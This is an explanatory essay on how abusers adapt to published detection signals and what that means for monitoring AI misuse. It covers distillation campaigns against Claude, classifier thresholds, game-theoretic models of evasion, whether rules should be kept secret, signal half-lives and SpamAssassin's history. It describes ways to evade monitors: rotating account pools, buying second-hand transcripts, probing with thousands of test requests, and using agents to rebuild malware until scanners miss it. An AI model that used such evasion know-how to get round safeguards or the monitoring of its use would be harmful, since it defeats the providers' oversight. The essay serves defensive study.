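# How abusers adapt to published detection signals, and what this means for monitoring AI misuse

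## What is a detection signal, and what happens once abusers know it?

A detection signal is an observable feature that a defender uses to decide that an account, message or session deserves scrutiny. Email providers, banks and game companies have long relied on such signals. Companies that sell access to AI models now use them to find people who use the models for fraud, hacking, weapons work or anything else their terms forbid. But abusers can learn what gives them away and stop doing it, and the signal then catches fewer of them.

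On February 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic described one such signal in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three AI laboratories of covert distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Anthropic said the laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A ​single request looked harmless, such as a typical prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic named the hallmarks as huge volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive structure, and content that matches what a model developer would want for training.

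Any laboratory that read the post knew what to change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. SenseTime bought some of its training data from vendors who sold other people's exchanges with Claude. A laboratory that buys data this way gets Claude's outputs without sending the telltale prompts itself.

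The dates don't support the conclusion that they learned to do this from the February post. One proxy network was mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests before the post appeared. Between February and September, Anthropic also banned accounts, strengthened its classifiers and changed how its models expose their reasoning, any of which could have prompted a change of method. High volume, the most obvious hallmark, persisted. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July.

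### Thresholds, recall and false alarms

Most detectors turn their signals into a score, and the defender picks a threshold above which a session gets a flag. Recall is the share of real abuse that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, 100 of them abusive, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

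| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

A reviewer who opens flagged sessions finds abuse about once in 112 tries; the other 99.1% of flags are false. With $p$ for the share of sessions that are abusive, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the chance that a flag is right is

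$$P(\text{abuse}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Because $p$ is tiny here, the term with $f$ far outweighs the others. Perfect recall would raise the chance that an alarm is correct only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas a tenfold cut in false positives would raise it to about 8%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about attacks on computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance. False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when abuse is not very rare. In a lecture example from the University of Texas at Austin, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time, yet about 92% of its alarms are false.

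The same arithmetic applies to current AI detectors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks, which are segments of an AI agent's activity log. A monitor that read only the text caught 72.7%. The threshold was set to flag at most 5% of benign logs. On the million sessions above, a 5% rate would mean roughly 50,000 false flags for 93 true ones. Ordinary traffic may well trigger the detector less often than the test data did, but a provider would probably still want a stricter threshold, which would catch less misuse.

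The table also makes false flags look easier to define than they are. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline. A defender who wants to find people with bad intentions would consider those flags correct, but one who wants to stop the model from giving harmful help would consider them wasted.

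Signal decay is the fall over time in the share of abuse that a fixed signal catches, and the half-life is the time the signal takes to lose half of its initial recall. If abusers adapt until recall in the example drops from 90% to 45%, true flags fall from 90 to 45 while false flags stay at 9,999. A defender who watches the total number of flags would see it fall by less than half a percent, from 10,089 to 10,044. When abuse is rare, a signal can therefore lose half its recall almost unnoticed, unless somebody finds the missed cases another way.

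### Where AI providers look

Usage monitoring, the analysis of prompts, outputs, accounts and patterns over time, happens in several layers. Text classifiers check what users send and what the model returns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes them as standard for frontier models, though they add delay and require extra computation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that requests that trigger a classifier on that model go to a less capable model instead, and the company accepts that this will hurt some legitimate users. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They need little computation, and Alfano and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.6% in output speed in one test, with the probe on its own extra processor. Account-level analysis looks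 across sessions at things like payment methods, timing and request metadata, and it supplied much of the evidence in the distillation campaigns. The last layer is human investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that reviews suspicious activity, tries to work out who is behind it, bans the accounts and uses its findings to improve classifiers. Through automated safeguards and these investigators, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

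### How a signal becomes known

A signal can become known because the defender publishes it, because abusers infer it from feedback, or because it leaks or someone reverse-engineers it.

A disclosed signal is one that the defender has described publicly in enough detail for an abuser to act on. How much detail is enough depends on the signal. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists what ChatGPT uses to estimate whether a user is under 18, including account age, times of activity during the day, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation. These signals are used to estimate age rather than detect abuse, but the disclosure is unusually plain. A teenager can give a false age in seconds but has to wait for a new account to become old. The list also omits the signals' weights and any threshold,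 so a teenager trying to change the estimate would still have to guess a lot.

Feedback is anything that tells an abuser whether an attempt was detected, such as a block, a warning or a ban. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes attackers who don't know how the detector works. They submit samples, see which ones pass and base later attempts on those. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites an earlier finding that malware developers often run early versions through public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. Anthropic reported a similar case in AI, in which one laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. The feedback in that case was whether the laboratory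 got what it wanted, which a provider can hardly conceal.

Explicit warnings add to this, and users share them. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, its cybersecurity and biology filters told users when they had triggered them, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples were already spreading online. For requests about building frontier AI models, Anthropic first tried safeguards that would limit the model's help without telling the user, which Willison (2026) drew attention to on June 10 in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. By the next day, Anthropic was referring to the description of these safeguards as one of an "initial version" in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). A milder option is delayed enforcement, where the defender acts later or in batches so that abusers cannot tell what gave them away.

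Abusers can reverse engineer a detection signal without the defender's cooperation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* describes outside coding tools that identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as the company's own program, so that customers could run them on flat-rate subscriptions. Their developers must have worked out what the genuine program sends. Anthropic tightened the check in January 2026, and its abuse filters mistakenly banned some accounts in the process. Two months later, the source code of that program, Claude Code, leaked. Such a leak would expose any check written into the code, although Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched it for the names of software vendors, not for detection rules.

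Publication is the only one of these routes that the defender fully controls. Whether publishing does much harm depends on how much abusers would have learned anyway.

### Who the abusers are

Casual abusers don't have much at stake and usually aren't very skilled. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED story from June 2026, describes startups, researchers and enthusiasts who find ways around Anthropic's ban on use from China because they consider Claude the best assistant available. Many of them mean no harm beyond breaking the terms of service. Few would have much success alone, but they trade accounts and can buy access from resellers.

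The resellers are commercial abusers, who treat detection as a business expense. The studio behind a network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic shut out in 2026, was also a commercial abuser. Its AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and it varied the code from app to app so that app stores would not link them. Commercial actors also give up when an approach is no longer profitable. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu abandoned its attempt to distill Fable's hacking skills after the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models that its staff judged to have weaker safeguards.

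State-backed abusers are harder to discourage. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that it linked to the group Midnight Blizzard. The operation used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

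Anthropic's investigators say that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, since AI gives a lone operator abilities that once took a team. Persistence probably distinguishes these groups better than skill does, as does what each group will pay or give up to stop showing a signal (the adaptation cost).

### Decay and ordinary drift

A signal can also become less useful when nobody is trying to evade it. Concept drift is change over time in the data a detector receives, whatever the cause. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, tracked the vocabulary of one archive of spam through 2002. The word "christmas" surged late in the year, and the vocabulary of a Nigerian money scam surged in a single week in spring. In April 2003, a flood of advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards came and went. A filter that had learned those words would have lost recall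 because the sellers moved on. Over the same years, spammers also broke up words with stray punctuation and padded messages with innocent vocabulary to evade filters.

Sethi and Kantardzic call deliberate drift "adversarial drift". It changes only the malicious samples, depends on the particular detector in use, and aims to make that detector fail. The dependence on the detector best distinguishes it from other drift. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Only malicious traffic changed, and a signal tuned to the old pattern might have missed some of it, but MiniMax switched to get a better model, not to avoid detection. One way to tell evasion from other drift would be to track a comparable feature that no detector uses. If that feature fades as fast as the signal in use, evasion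 is probably not the main cause.

In practice, both kinds of drift occur together. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) argues that the deliberate drift is partly predictable, because malware authors prefer small, easy changes that disrupt the pattern the detector relies on.

### Incidental and intrinsic signals

Easy changes like these remove incidental signals, which come from how someone carries out the abuse. An intrinsic signal comes from the harmful goal itself, so an abuser can't easily remove it without giving up some of that goal. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) makes a similar distinction for malicious PDF files. Its "conserved features" are those an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the attack. Other features, such as whether the file names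 an author, predict malice very well only because attackers are lazy. Statistical selection on past data did not recover the conserved features, since a lazy habit can predict malice just as well until attackers have a reason to change it.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at the security non-profit MITRE, turns the distinction into a five-level scale. The lowest level covers values that are trivial to change, such as file names and network addresses. The second covers features of tools the attacker brings, and the third covers features of tools already on the target system. The fourth covers behavior an attacker can avoid only by carrying out the technique in a substantially different way, and the fifth covers behavior that no version of the technique can avoid. A rule that requires two signals together scores as low as the weaker one, because an attacker can evade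 it by dropping either. On this scale, the accounts in a distillation campaign rank near the bottom and the need for a great many model outputs ranks near the top, although buying transcripts second-hand hides even that need from the provider.

Defenders can't rely on intrinsic signals alone, because these signals tend to produce more false positives. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* notes that precision, the share of flags that are right, is high at the lowest levels and harder to achieve further up. A known malware file's fingerprint almost never matches an innocent file, but the behavior that an attack requires often occurs in ordinary work too. Two biology cases in Anthropic's September report are an extreme example. Researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. The biology classifier let most of it through by design,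 because the company saw no reliable way to infer intent from such technical requests. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, an incidental signal that a more careful user might not have shown.

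## When is it worth an abuser's while to change?

An abuser who learns of a detection signal can carry on as before or pay to stop showing it. Paying makes sense when it lowers the expected loss from detection by more than it costs. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for the chance of detection while the signal shows, $p_{\text{new}}$ for the chance once it is gone, $L$ for the loss that detection brings and $A$ for the adaptation cost. The abuser should adapt when

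$$(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}})\,L > A$$

Suppose that dropping the signal cuts the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.2, and that detection costs the abuser 500 dollars in lost accounts and income. The change saves 0.6 × 500 = 300 dollars on average, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. The cost includes any income lost because the abuse becomes less effective. A scammer can delete a link in a second, but a scam message without its link may earn nothing, which is why intrinsic signals are expensive to drop.

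Abusers can also quit or go elsewhere, which the inequality leaves out. Suppose the abuse would earn 350 dollars if nobody detected it. An abuser who carries on unchanged then expects to lose 50 dollars (350 − 0.8 × 500). Adapting for 200 dollars gives an expected profit of 50 dollars, so the abuser adapts. If adapting cost 280 dollars, it would still beat carrying on unchanged, but the abuser would expect to lose 30 dollars and would do better to quit. Harsher penalties therefore have a mixed effect. If $L$ doubles to 1,000 dollars, it becomes worth paying up to 600 dollars to drop the signal for anyone who continues, but the abuser who would have adapted for 200 dollars now expects to lose 50 dollars by doing so, and quits.

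*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a similar condition for loan applicants who can fake some of what they report. In its example, earning a credential takes 0.6 units of effort, inflating a reported income takes 0.3, and inflating a statement of assets takes 0.2. An applicant caught faking ends up 2 units worse off than an accepted one. If the lender's checks catch 5% of fakes, each fake carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and inflating assets is still the applicant's best option, at a total of 0.3. If the checks catch 40%, the expected loss rises to 0.8. The totals for inflating income and assets are then 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

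If a defender closes only one route, the abuser can use another. With the same numbers, if the lender checked assets at the 40% rate but income at the 5% rate, the applicant would fake income for 0.4. The calculation also depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the stakes, so rare checks with heavy penalties can deter as well as frequent checks with light ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that a firm prefers rare checks with heavy penalties if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with light penalties.

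### A game between filter and spammer

The cost inequality treats the detector as fixed, but defenders respond too. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter in their model is naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word and flags a message when the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold. If $x$ is the original message, $x'$ its cheapest successful disguise, $W(x,x')$ the cost of the changes and $\Delta U$ the gain from getting through, the spammer sends the disguise when

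$$W(x,x') < \Delta U$$

This is the cost inequality for the case where adapting cuts the chance of detection from 1 to 0.

The defender's best reply is to work backward. For each message that arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it:

$$P_{\text{sent}}(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,\to\, x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

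Here $x \to x'$ means that a spammer who started with $x$ would send $x'$, which may be the same message if disguise is unnecessary or takes more effort than it is worth. Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They set the gain from getting through at 20 units, enough to offset the effort of adding or replacing 20 words. When they measured effort by added length instead, the gain offset 200 added characters.

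| Simulated spammer's method | Spam caught by standard filter | Spam caught by opponent-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 387 (80%) | not applicable |
| Adding words, fixed cost per word | 0 (0%) | 388 (81%) |
| Adding words, cost by length | 4 (1%) | 387 (80%) |
| Swapping in synonyms | 73 (15%) | 317 (66%) |

The opponent-aware filter achieved this with at most one false alarm. But its success owes a lot to the setup. Each side knew the other's costs, and the simulated spammers assumed the filter didn't account for their evasion, so they did exactly what it had predicted. A real spammer who expected the opponent-aware filter would act differently.

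When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The simulated spammers padded their messages with words typical of legitimate email, the filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate email, and the spammers dropped them. Once the words no longer appeared in spam, the filter treated them as signs of legitimate email again, and the spammers went back to using them. If real abusers behave this way, a signal that has stopped working may be worth keeping, because it could start working again after they forget about it.

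### When the defender moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a defender who commits to a public rule and has to live with the response. One player, called Jury, publishes a classifier $f$. The other, called Contestant, sees it and may change an input $x$ into $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Acceptance pays Contestant 1 and rejection pays −1, so a switch from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. Contestant therefore moves to the cheapest accepted input if it costs less than 2 to reach, and otherwise stays put. With $\Delta(x)$ for the input after this response and $h(x)$ for the correct decision on the original, Jury's best achievable accuracy is

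$$\max_{f}\; \Pr\big[\,h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\,\big]$$

The main theorem concerns costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable. In the simplest case, every input $x$ has a cost level $g(x)$, and moving from $x$ to $y$ costs the increase in level, if any: $c(x,y) = \max\{0,\, g(y) - g(x)\}$. Jury can then use an efficient algorithm to get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy, with a rule that accepts everything above some level of $g$. If everyone above level 5 deserves acceptance, Jury sets the bar at 7, because only they will find it worthwhile to reach that level. The rule ignores any feature that people can change for free, however well it predicted the right answer in past data. Hardt and colleagues give the example of the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school until parents learn that an admissions office is counting them.

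They tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Their cost function measured the revenue a spammer would lose, so removing a web address cost much more than writing a longer message. When they simulated gaming, their classifier beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming or when they deliberately gave it inaccurate costs. They called the cost values "rather arbitrary", so the test supports the approach more than any particular estimate of what spammers would lose.

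Hardt and colleagues proved that for less orderly costs, even coming close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is also intractable under a standard assumption. A defender with an elaborate detector probably can't calculate the ideal rule, even with perfect knowledge of abusers' costs.

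The higher bar is also less suited to abuse monitoring than to school admissions, because it relies on deserving people who start just below it to make the effort to clear it. Ordinary customers of an email service or an AI company make no such effort and usually don't know the bar exists. If the defender demands stronger evidence of innocence, the customers who fall short become false positives.

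### Learning a rule by trial

In both games, the opponent knows the classifier fully. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered an adversary who can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The adversary needs to find just one message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost, without having to reconstruct the whole rule. Lowd and Meek called a type of classifier learnable if the number of trials this takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which depends on factors such as the number of features the classifier uses.

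They proved that linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, are learnable in this sense. If the features are continuous, the adversary can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. If they are yes-or-no features that all cost the same to change, the adversary can get within a factor of two. This holds even though determining whether a given feature matters can be intractable. Some other rules offer much better protection. For example, if a rule lets through only two specific inputs and the adversary knows the higher-cost one, finding the lower-cost one may take an exponential number of guesses.

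Lowd and Meek also ran simulated attacks on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of trials ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter type and the adversary's word list. More than half of the successful searches ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search failed at the first step. The algorithm was generic, and Lowd and Meek expected that someone who knew the field could succeed with far fewer trials.

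The cost of adapting depends partly on the number of trials. Someone who tests messages on a private mailbox spends almost nothing per trial. But if one trial in a hundred led to the loss of a ten-dollar account, 9,000 trials would cost 900 dollars and 261,000 would cost 26,100. The laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests to Claude showed that a large number of trials alone doesn't deter a well-funded abuser. Lowd and Meek left open how much the knowledge gained from trials would be worth against a filter that its owner frequently retrains.

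### Does it help to hide the rule?

If learning a rule costs money, hiding it seems an obvious way to make adaptation more expensive. Hardt and colleagues were doubtful. "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", they wrote, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, found a further problem, which is that secrecy can make the defender's own decisions worse. They defined the price of opacity as

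$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

where the first term is the error rate when people respond to their own estimate $\hat f$ of the rule, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, the defender does better by publishing.

A small mistake by the people being assessed can have a large effect. Suppose a lender approves scores of 10 or more, and applicants can raise their scores by up to 2 points. If the lender publishes the cutoff, everyone who starts at 8 or above gets a loan. If applicants believe the cutoff is 9.8, those between 8 and 9.8 raise their scores only to 9.8, and those between 9.8 and 10 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The lender rejects all of them. Overestimating the cutoff does less damage. If applicants believe it is 10.2, only those between 8 and 8.2 lose out, because they wrongly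 think they can't reach it.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that keeping a rule secret raises the error rate whenever the share of people whose outcome changes because of the secrecy is more than twice the error rate under the published rule. They also simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when each applicant learned from a handful of past decisions, and about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under a secret one when they had little information about it.

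This is a good argument for publishing a credit score, but it applies poorly to abuse detection. In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, anyone whose outcome depends on secrecy passes under the published rule and fails under the hidden one. The price of opacity is therefore the share of deserving people whom secrecy shuts out, minus the share of undeserving people it shuts out. The first group is large in lending because honest applicants also have to change their behavior to qualify. If honest users never adjust their behavior, that group is empty, and the only effect hiding a given rule can have is to stop more abusers. Legitimate security researchers may be an exception, since they sometimes need to know how to avoid a flag. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a case where the price was negative, meaning that hiding the rule reduced errors.

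Secrecy may still hurt the defender over time, because it can make it harder to tell what people are responding to. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies repeated play where people react to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ governs the weighting, which is a factor of ten at $\gamma = 0.9$. This bound is for the worst case, so typical losses could be much smaller.

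A defender can also publish part of a rule. In the model in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the defender announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people who score at least 1.9 are qualified, and acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 1 point. If the defender has to announce the exact threshold, the best choice is 2. Everyone who scores above 1 then has reason to reach it, and only 55% of decisions are right.

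Suppose people know only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and they give 1.8 a 90% probability. Unqualified people go no further than 1.8, or stay where they are if they already have more, because an extra 10% chance of passing isn't worth the last step to 2. They all fail, because the threshold is actually 2. Qualified people are close enough to 2 to take that step, so every decision is right.

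The example supports partial disclosure less than it appears to. The people in it already consider only 1.8 and 2 as possible thresholds, so announcing those two tells them nothing, and the defender would do just as well by staying silent. The example also requires unqualified people to be badly wrong, but an abuser who can try again would notice after a few failures that 1.8 isn't enough.

Choosing a detection rule at random might protect a defender for longer than keeping a fixed rule secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) points out that people who can observe a fixed hidden rule's decisions can in principle work out the rule. If the defender instead draws the rule at random from a published mixture, abusers can know the entire mixture and still not know which rule they will face. They could prepare for every rule in it, but that would usually take more effort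 than preparing for one. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) analyzes a related design, in which the defender reveals a range of rules and privately chooses one. There, too, full disclosure isn't always the best policy, though some transparency can help. All these results come from models and simulations, whereas a field experiment on disclosed rules has measured how people actually respond.

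### How real abusers differ from the ones in the models

Real abusers have very different amounts to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for this and find that even the best uniform rate of checking deters only some people, so some evasion remains. An abuser with disposable accounts may not bother to adapt. With the detection rates from the first example, dropping the signal is worth at most $3 to someone who loses only a $5 account, and buying another account may be easier. Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first looks like this kind of choice.

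Abusers also share tools, whereas in the games above each abuser pays separately. Suppose a method of hiding the signal costs 30,000 dollars to develop. No single abuser who stands to save 300 dollars would pay for it, but a developer with more than 100 such customers could charge each a little under 300 dollars and make a profit. With 1,000 customers, the cost falls to 30 dollars each. Prices for video game cheats are one of the few direct measures of what such adaptation costs. Because abusers share tools, a signal may also work for months and then stop catching hundreds of them in the week a tool appears.

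A provider that looks only at recall can mistakenly conclude that a signal is failing when it has driven abusers to another target. Suppose a provider has 100 abusers, of whom 80 show the signal, so recall is 80%. If 60 of those 80 leave for a competitor with weaker checks, the signal catches 20 of the remaining 40. Recall has fallen to 50%, although none of the abusers has stopped showing the signal. The provider now has 60 fewer abusers, and the competitor has 60 more.

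Real abusers seldom know $p_{\text{old}}$ or $p_{\text{new}}$. After a ban, they may change several habits at once, including some that nobody was monitoring, or they may blame the wrong habit and keep showing the signal. Others never learn that an easy change would have let them avoid detection. These mistakes tend to slow the signal's decay, but feedback helps abusers correct them.

### From individual choices to a half-life

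Since nobody can observe every abuser's costs, a defender needs some summary of how fast a signal loses value, such as its half-life $h$. If recall starts at $r_0$ and the decay is exponential, recall after $t$ days is

$$r(t) = r_0 \, 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose that the defender refreshes the detector every $T$ days, and that each refresh restores recall to $r_0$. Averaging $r(t)$ over one interval gives

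$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T r_0\,2^{-t/h}\,dt = r_0\,\frac{1 - 2^{-T/h}}{(T \ln 2)/h}$$

With an initial recall of 80% and a refresh every 28 days, a signal with a 14-day half-life averages about 43%, and one with a 180-day half-life about 76%. Just before the refresh, the first is down to 20% and the second to 72%. Other intervals give these averages:

| Half-life | Refresh every 7 days | Every 28 days | Every 90 days |
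|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 68% | 43% | 18% |
| 60 days | 77% | 68% | 50% |
| 180 days | 79% | 76% | 68% |

Only the ratio of $T$ to $h$ matters, so a weekly refresh of a signal with a 14-day half-life does as well as a quarterly refresh of one with a 180-day half-life. To keep average recall at three quarters of its initial value, or 60% in this example, the defender has to refresh about every 0.87 half-lives, which is every 12 days for the short-lived signal and every 157 days for the long-lived one.

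Exponential decay is a modeling assumption. It would be accurate if all the abuse that a signal still catches had the same chance each day of starting to evade it. A shared tool would make recall drop suddenly instead, and the cycles that Dalvi and colleagues found would restore some of it. An intrinsic signal's recall may level off above half its initial value, in which case the signal has no half-life.

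Differences between abusers also distort the estimate. Suppose half of the abuse a signal catches comes from people who adapt quickly, with a half-life of 7 days, and half from people who adapt slowly, with a half-life of 180 days. Recall starts at 80% and falls to 40% after about 24 days. A defender who extrapolated from that 24-day half-life would expect recall to be below 1% by day 180, but it would still be 20%. A half-life measured in the first few weeks can therefore make a signal look nearly worthless even though it will keep catching the slower abusers for months.

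## How long did spam signals last?

Email spam has left the longest record of what happens to detection signals once abusers can learn about them. Bruce Guenter has collected spam in a public archive since 1998. The developers of one popular filter also published all their rules, so researchers can run old rules on newer spam and count the matches. The developers reported that some rules became useless within a week, while others kept working for years. It is hard to tell how much of a decline in matches came from spammers reacting to the filter.

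### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter for mail servers. Its developers write rules, each of which checks a message for one feature, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra" or a subject line in capital letters. Each rule has a score. The filter adds up the scores of all the rules that a message matches and labels the message spam if the total reaches a threshold, usually 5:

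$$\sum_i s_i m_i \ge 5$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of rule $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the message matches that rule and 0 if it doesn't. A message that matches rules worth 2.2, 1.9 and 1.3 points gets 5.4 and counts as spam. Without the feature that triggers the 1.3-point rule, it would get 4.1 and pass.

According to SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, the developers set the scores by training a perceptron, a simple neural network, to keep both missed spam and false positives low. One set of scores, in SpamAssassin's *50 scores*, aimed for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. Because the program fits all the scores together, a strong rule can get a lower score than a weaker one if the messages it matches usually match several other rules too.

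Anyone can download SpamAssassin's rules and their scores, so every rule is a disclosed signal. A spammer only has to evade enough rules to keep a message's score below 5, and the filter can still catch a message after one rule stops matching it. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, ran the filter on 169,274 spam messages and found that each matched about nine rules on average. Most research on SpamAssassin measures the share of spam that matches a particular rule. That share is the recall the rule would have on its own, and it can collapse while the whole filter's recall hardly changes.

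### One public rule over a year

SpamAssassin's developers disagreed about how long a rule could stay effective once it was public. In 2005 one of them, Justin Mason, traced the history of one rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, a post on jmason.ie. The rule detected a certain format of MIME boundary, the string of characters that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of the spam the developers had collected between January 2004 and May 2005, and none of the legitimate mail.

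A contributor submitted the rule on May 15, 2004, and it was in the project's public code repository a day later. Ordinary users got it in mid-September with release 3.0.0. Mason counted the rule's matches in two-hour windows and saw little change during the four months when only people who looked in the repository could have known about it. After the release, its effectiveness declined a little more, but very slowly. A year after publication, it still matched a good portion of spam.

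Mason had two explanations. Many spammers used pirated copies of spam-sending programs, so they couldn't get updates through legitimate channels even if the programs' authors removed the feature that gave the spam away. Spammers also probably had little to gain from evading SpamAssassin, because AOL's filters protected far more potential victims.

Mason picked this one rule to show that very successful rules can last a long time, so it isn't evidence of how many do. Mason also judged the decline from a graph and gave no figures for its start and end, so we can't calculate a half-life from the post.

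Other examples from the project support the first explanation. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes a delay of up to several months between a new rule and the spammers' response, because developers have to fix the sending software and spammers then have to upgrade. Many spammers kept using old versions for years, and some didn't change their text. A rule that looked for the phrase "My Wife, Jody", from a 1990s chain letter, was still matching new spam many years later because people who forward chain letters tend to copy them word for word.

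Loren Wilton, who took part in the project's planning, had a very different impression. In SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, Wilton wrote that a rule lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, once someone posted its exact text on the users' mailing list. If the decline was exponential, the half-life was about seven hours. Within a week the rule was nearly useless, although some rules recovered a few months later. Oddly, rules that anyone could download from the project's servers didn't seem to decline this way, and neither did rules that people discussed on the list without posting them.

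Wilton gave no data, so the 80% figure is best treated as an experienced user's impression. It may still be consistent with Mason's graph. Mason's rule looked for a trace left by the sending software, and a spammer with a pirated copy couldn't easily remove that trace. If people instead mostly posted rules about the wording of current spam, a spammer could have changed the wording the same day.

SpamAssassin's developers complained on a planning page that good rules lost their effectiveness before the next release could deliver them. For a while, the project offered the "sought" ruleset, now discontinued, whose rules a program extracted from fresh spam every four hours. With a half-life of seven hours, a refresh every four hours would keep average recall at about 82% of its initial value.

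### Six filters and twelve years of spam

A broader study, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010), avoids the problem of hand-picked rules. The researchers ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages from Guenter's archive. The messages dated from 1998 to early 2010 and came from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers switched off the rules that depend on outside blacklists because they couldn't reconstruct the lists' earlier contents.

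The developers discarded rules quickly. In each of the five later releases, they dropped between 26% and 53% of the previous release's rules. The first big cut, of 347 rules out of 655, came after nine months. Calais Guerra and colleagues took the removals as evidence that many rules no longer matched what spammers did, though developers might have removed some for other reasons, such as false positives.

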